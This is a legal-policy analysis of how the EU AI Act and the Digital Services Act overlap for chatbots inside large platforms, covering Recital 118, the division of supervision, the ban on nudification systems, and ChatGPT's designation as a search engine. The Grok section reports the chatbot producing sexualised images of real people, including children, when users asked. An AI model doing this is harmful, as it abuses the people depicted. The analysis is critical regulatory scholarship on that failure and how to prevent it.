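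Recital 118 does not specify who has to notice such a risk. The platform's auditor checks compliance with the DSA, so the audit does not cover risks outside the DSA. That leaves the model's provider, the AI Office and its scientific panel, and independent researchers to notice it. Companies find dangerous capabilities mainly by testing for them, so a provider that relied on the presumption to skip the tests would seldom identify anything that could defeat it. The presumption therefore makes sense only for a provider that has already tested its model.

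### How much weight a recital has

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the 2026 amendment, says that a recital is not binding by itself but guides how courts and regulators interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that nobody can rely on a recital to depart from the articles of the same law. Article 55 of the AI Act contains no exception for models inside platforms, but the presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards is in the Act's articles.

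A provider that did nothing under Article 55 and relied on Recital 118 would therefore have a weak defence. The recital is more useful for deciding how much more evidence the AI Office should request. If a platform has already measured how often its chatbot gives wrong answers about elections, the office has good reason to accept those figures instead of ordering a second study.

The 2026 amendment is more cautious. Its Recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems in very large platforms, but preserves the AI Office's power to investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. This sets the order of the work without presuming the result. It is also only a recital, and it concerns AI systems, whereas the exception in Recital 118 concerns models.

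### Who supervises what

The amendment gives the AI Office sole authority over two groups of AI systems, and Digital Policy Alert dates the start of these powers to 2 August 2026. The dividing lines are clearest from examples:

| AI system or user | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A chatbot that is part of a designated platform, or is itself designated | AI Office |
| An application whose maker belongs to the same group as the maker of its general-purpose model | AI Office, with exceptions |
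| An application built on another group's model, outside any designated platform | National authority |
| An unrelated employer that uses any of these systems | National authority |
| A system that an EU institution uses | European Data Protection Supervisor |

The second row covers whole groups, so a company cannot change its supervisor by putting its model and chatbot into separate subsidiaries. Border control authorities and financial institutions are among the exceptions and stay with national authorities, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The Commission is also responsible for any outside assessment that a system under the AI Office's authority needs before sale, so it would later have to enforce the rules against a product whose approval it had overseen.

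One company's tool can have two supervisors. If a professional network's ranking tool rejects an applicant unfairly, the AI Office can investigate the network as the tool's provider, but a national authority has to investigate the employer. The applicant may not know whether the network or the employer caused the rejection.

The Commission supervises the platform under the DSA, and the AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. Calvet-Bademunt and Barata pointed out in 2024 that the same department enforces both laws. Yet under Recital 32, authorities may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Officials who learned from a DSA file that a chatbot lacked basic filters would have to request the same facts again under the AI Act or get the company's permission to use them. The DSA team can ask the AI Office for its opinion on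 a risk assessment made under the AI Act and on whether one of the Act's bans applies.

This restriction has a fair reason, since a company that answers questions in one case should know which accusations it faces. But it makes the gap in Recital 118 worse, because the officials reading the DSA file are the best placed to see a risk that the DSA does not cover, and they may be unable to pass on what they find. Companies that want less paperwork could solve much of this problem by consenting to the sharing.

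### Grok on X

Hacker and colleagues call Grok on X "a nearly perfect example" of the systemic risk that arises when a platform spreads a model's harmful output. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which belongs to the same group as X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could give Grok a photograph of a real person and a short instruction, and it would produce an image of that person undressed or in a sexualised position. Some of the victims were children. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that spread on X, a figure from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate.

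Anyone who appeared in a photograph could become a victim, even without an account. Making the image required no skill, and the platform already had an audience for it.

By then X had produced three yearly risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a risk. The omission from the September 2023 report means little, because xAI released Grok only that November. The later omissions are much harder to excuse. They would be lawful only if Grok lay outside X's service and its "related systems", the term that sets the limits of an assessment under Article 34. Vergnolle examined the company structure and the technical links between X and Grok, and concluded that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system. This is surely right for a chatbot that answers in public replies on X. A separate Grok app would be a closer case, since its images reach X only when somebody uploads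 them.

X's reports also show how a platform can reach a low rating by assessing a risk too narrowly. X's discussion of protecting minors was mostly about checking users' ages and controlling minors' access to the service. It acknowledged that child sexual abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item", arguing that its controls were managing it. Hash-matching, the standard control, cannot recognise an image that a chatbot has just generated, so a rating based on old images could not remain valid once the service itself produced new ones.

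The Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026 into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of Grok before adding it to the service. The investigation was still pending on 3 December 2026.

That is not unusually slow. Also on 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a preliminary finding about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission had opened the proceedings in April 2024. At the same pace, X would receive a preliminary finding on Grok in the second half of 2028. The Meta finding shows how detailed the Commission's criticism can be. The Commission objects that Meta failed to assess specific tactics that scammers use repeatedly, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through four yearly reports.

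Part of the Grok case should be quicker to resolve. As in the TikTok Lite case, the Commission could first decide whether X had assessed the risks of image editing before launching it, and leave the harder question of whether its safeguards were adequate for later.

### Which safeguard should have caught it

| Safeguard | In force in late 2025? | Could it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before launch (DSA, Article 34) | Yes | Yes, with a few simple tests |
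| Mitigation (DSA, Article 35) | Yes | Yes, once X had identified the risk |
| Yearly audit (DSA, Article 37) | Yes | Unlikely, because it looks back over the past year |
| Assessment of the model (AI Act, Article 55) | Yes, but without fines until August 2026 | Doubtful |
| Ban on such systems (AI Act, Article 5) | No | It would have required safeguards against much of it |

The assessment before launch should have caught that the tool would remove clothing from photographs of real people. A tool that alters anyone's photograph, on a network where the result can spread at once, is clearly a function likely to have a critical impact. A tester who typed a dozen obvious requests would have found the problem in an afternoon. X could then have blocked such edits, or kept the feature off the public network until it had a working filter.

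Article 55 would have offered weaker protection. Far less capable image models can also make fake nudes, so the risk may not count as specific to the most advanced models. Grok was dangerous largely because it was built into X.

A filter alone would have needed to be very good. Vergnolle cites an estimate of 83.5 million monthly Grok users in the last quarter of 2025. If one user in a thousand asked for one such image a month, a filter that stopped 99% of the requests would still let through 835 images a month. People would have to handle those cases, but Grok's safety team reportedly had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents, or one for about every 28 to 42 million users.

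### What the new ban adds

The AI Act's ban on "nudification" systems has applied since 2 December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed it, given that the DSA already required X to act. For Grok, the ban adds a direct duty on the chatbot's provider and a higher maximum fine, but it does not cover images from before it took effect. The Commission could punish X for the original scandal only under the DSA.

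The ban's rule on intimate images covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. The amendment's recitals exclude partly nude images that show neither, so a chatbot that edits a photograph to show a stranger in a bikini would not breach this rule. Separate rules define child sexual abuse material. X would still have to assess the bikini images under Article 34, which covers gender-based violence and fundamental rights. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's mark-up, the AI Act imposes no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a user who makes such an image at home would be liable under criminal law, if at all.

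The ban fills a gap for small websites that exist only to undress people, because the DSA's systemic-risk duties never applied to them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular sites still accessible in the EU a day after the ban began. One day is too short to judge enforcement, but many of these sites will answer to national authorities, which were slow to get organised. The Act does speed up their work by giving other countries 30 days, instead of three months, to object when one country bans a prohibited system.

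The Commission has also asked Apple, Google and Meta, which distribute sexualised deepfake apps, how they keep the apps from spreading (Benton, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*, 2026). Its guidelines on the ban are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). Providers therefore have to comply before they know how the Commission will judge whether a safeguard is "reasonable and adequate".

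### ChatGPT as a search engine

In 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Barata thought that a standalone chatbot would fit none of the DSA's broad categories of service, which involve transmitting, temporarily storing or hosting other people's content. They also saw that chatbots able to search the web were making the classification less clear. According to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot with that status.

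OpenAI reported about 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times the Digital Services Act's threshold. The additional duties do not apply yet because OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

The user figure covers only search, and many ChatGPT conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions. By contrast, Snapchat's designation rested on its social network, not its messaging. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" of the search engine, a term that also matters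 in the Grok case. If the Commission explains in that case what counts as related, it will help settle how far OpenAI's duty to assess ChatGPT extends.

A full assessment would follow the four areas of Article 34, with questions suited to a chatbot:

| Risk area | What OpenAI could examine |
|---|---|
| Illegal content | Whether answers lead people to illegal goods or contain illegal material |
| Fundamental rights | False claims about real people; which news publishers ChatGPT cites, and how many readers they lose |
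| Elections, public debate and security | Errors about voting, parties and candidates, in each EU language |
| Health, minors and well-being | Harmful medical answers, responses to users in crisis, emotional dependence |

Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, because this affects the quality of its answers and the survival of the press. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is already using the DSA's data access rules to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. OpenAI will also have to assess its advertising system, since it has announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe.

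Small error rates matter at this scale. If one in a hundred of the 159.1 million users asks how to vote, and 2% of those users get a wrong answer, ChatGPT misinforms about 32,000 people. OpenAI would need to know whether the errors are spread across Europe or concentrated in one small country before an election, because concentrated errors could do far more damage.

An assessment limited to ChatGPT's search function could examine in detail how the chatbot cites newspapers, but it would exclude some of the most serious questions because it leaves out chat. For example, a teenager may talk to ChatGPT about self-harm every night without ever triggering a web search.

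The designation also makes Recital 118 far more important. From January 2027, OpenAI's models will run inside a designated search engine, so OpenAI could try to claim the presumption for some of the most capable models in the world. It would be perverse if a model faced fewer safety checks because its chatbot had become popular. Businesses also build their own products on the same models, and the DSA assessment of ChatGPT will not cover those products.

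### One assessment or two

Hacker and colleagues want closer coordination between the two regimes and a broader view of the risks from combining AI and platforms. Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, recommend joint guidance, coordinated enforcement and mutual recognition of assessments. Their examples of mutual recognition come from data protection and fundamental rights, but the idea would also suit a chatbot on a platform. Together, these proposals point towards a joint assessment with separate parts on the model, the platform and how they interact.

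The part on how they interact would add the most. Imagine a chatbot that wrongly produces a sexualised image of a real person once in every 10,000 image requests, on a platform where it receives 5 million requests a day:

| What the company measures | Result |
|---|---|
| The model alone | A failure rate of 0.01% |
| The platform alone, with 10 billion views of posts a day | 1 million views of such images, or 0.01% of all views |
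| Both together | 500 new images a day, each with an average of 2,000 views |

Either percentage would look negligible if reported separately. Together they show that there are hundreds of potential victims a day, and that the platform could help them by making the model refuse more reliably or by stopping the ranking algorithm from promoting its images.

The main objection to overlapping duties is that they cost money without making anyone safer. Karathanasis argues that vague terms in both laws lead companies to "over-assess", producing exhaustive studies to protect themselves legally rather than to prevent harm, and that the burden is worst for small companies. He recommends clearer guidance on severity and probability, and a "once only" rule so that companies would not have to report the same facts twice. Graux and colleagues find that each law is reasonable on its own but that together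 they can produce duplicate or inconsistent requirements.

The argument about small companies is weak for this overlap because few of them have 45 million users in the EU or one of the most advanced models, let alone both. The complaint has more substance for the large groups that have both. The same test of a chatbot's election answers could appear in a yearly DSA assessment and in a Model Report under the Code, in different formats, for two teams in the same Commission department.

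X's DSA reports contained no assessment of Grok, which is evidence against treating duplicate assessments as the main danger. Presuming that an assessment under one law satisfies the other would have been especially harmful in this case, because each team could have assumed that the other had done the work.

If the same staff wrote a single assessment for both laws and overlooked a danger, there would be no second assessment to catch it. It would be better to share the facts but keep the judgments separate. A company would submit each test result once and consent to its use under both laws. The DSA team would then judge the effects on the platform's users, while the AI Office would judge the model, including its use outside the platform. This would remove most of the duplicate paperwork without letting a social network's auditor decide whether a model can help someone build a weapon.
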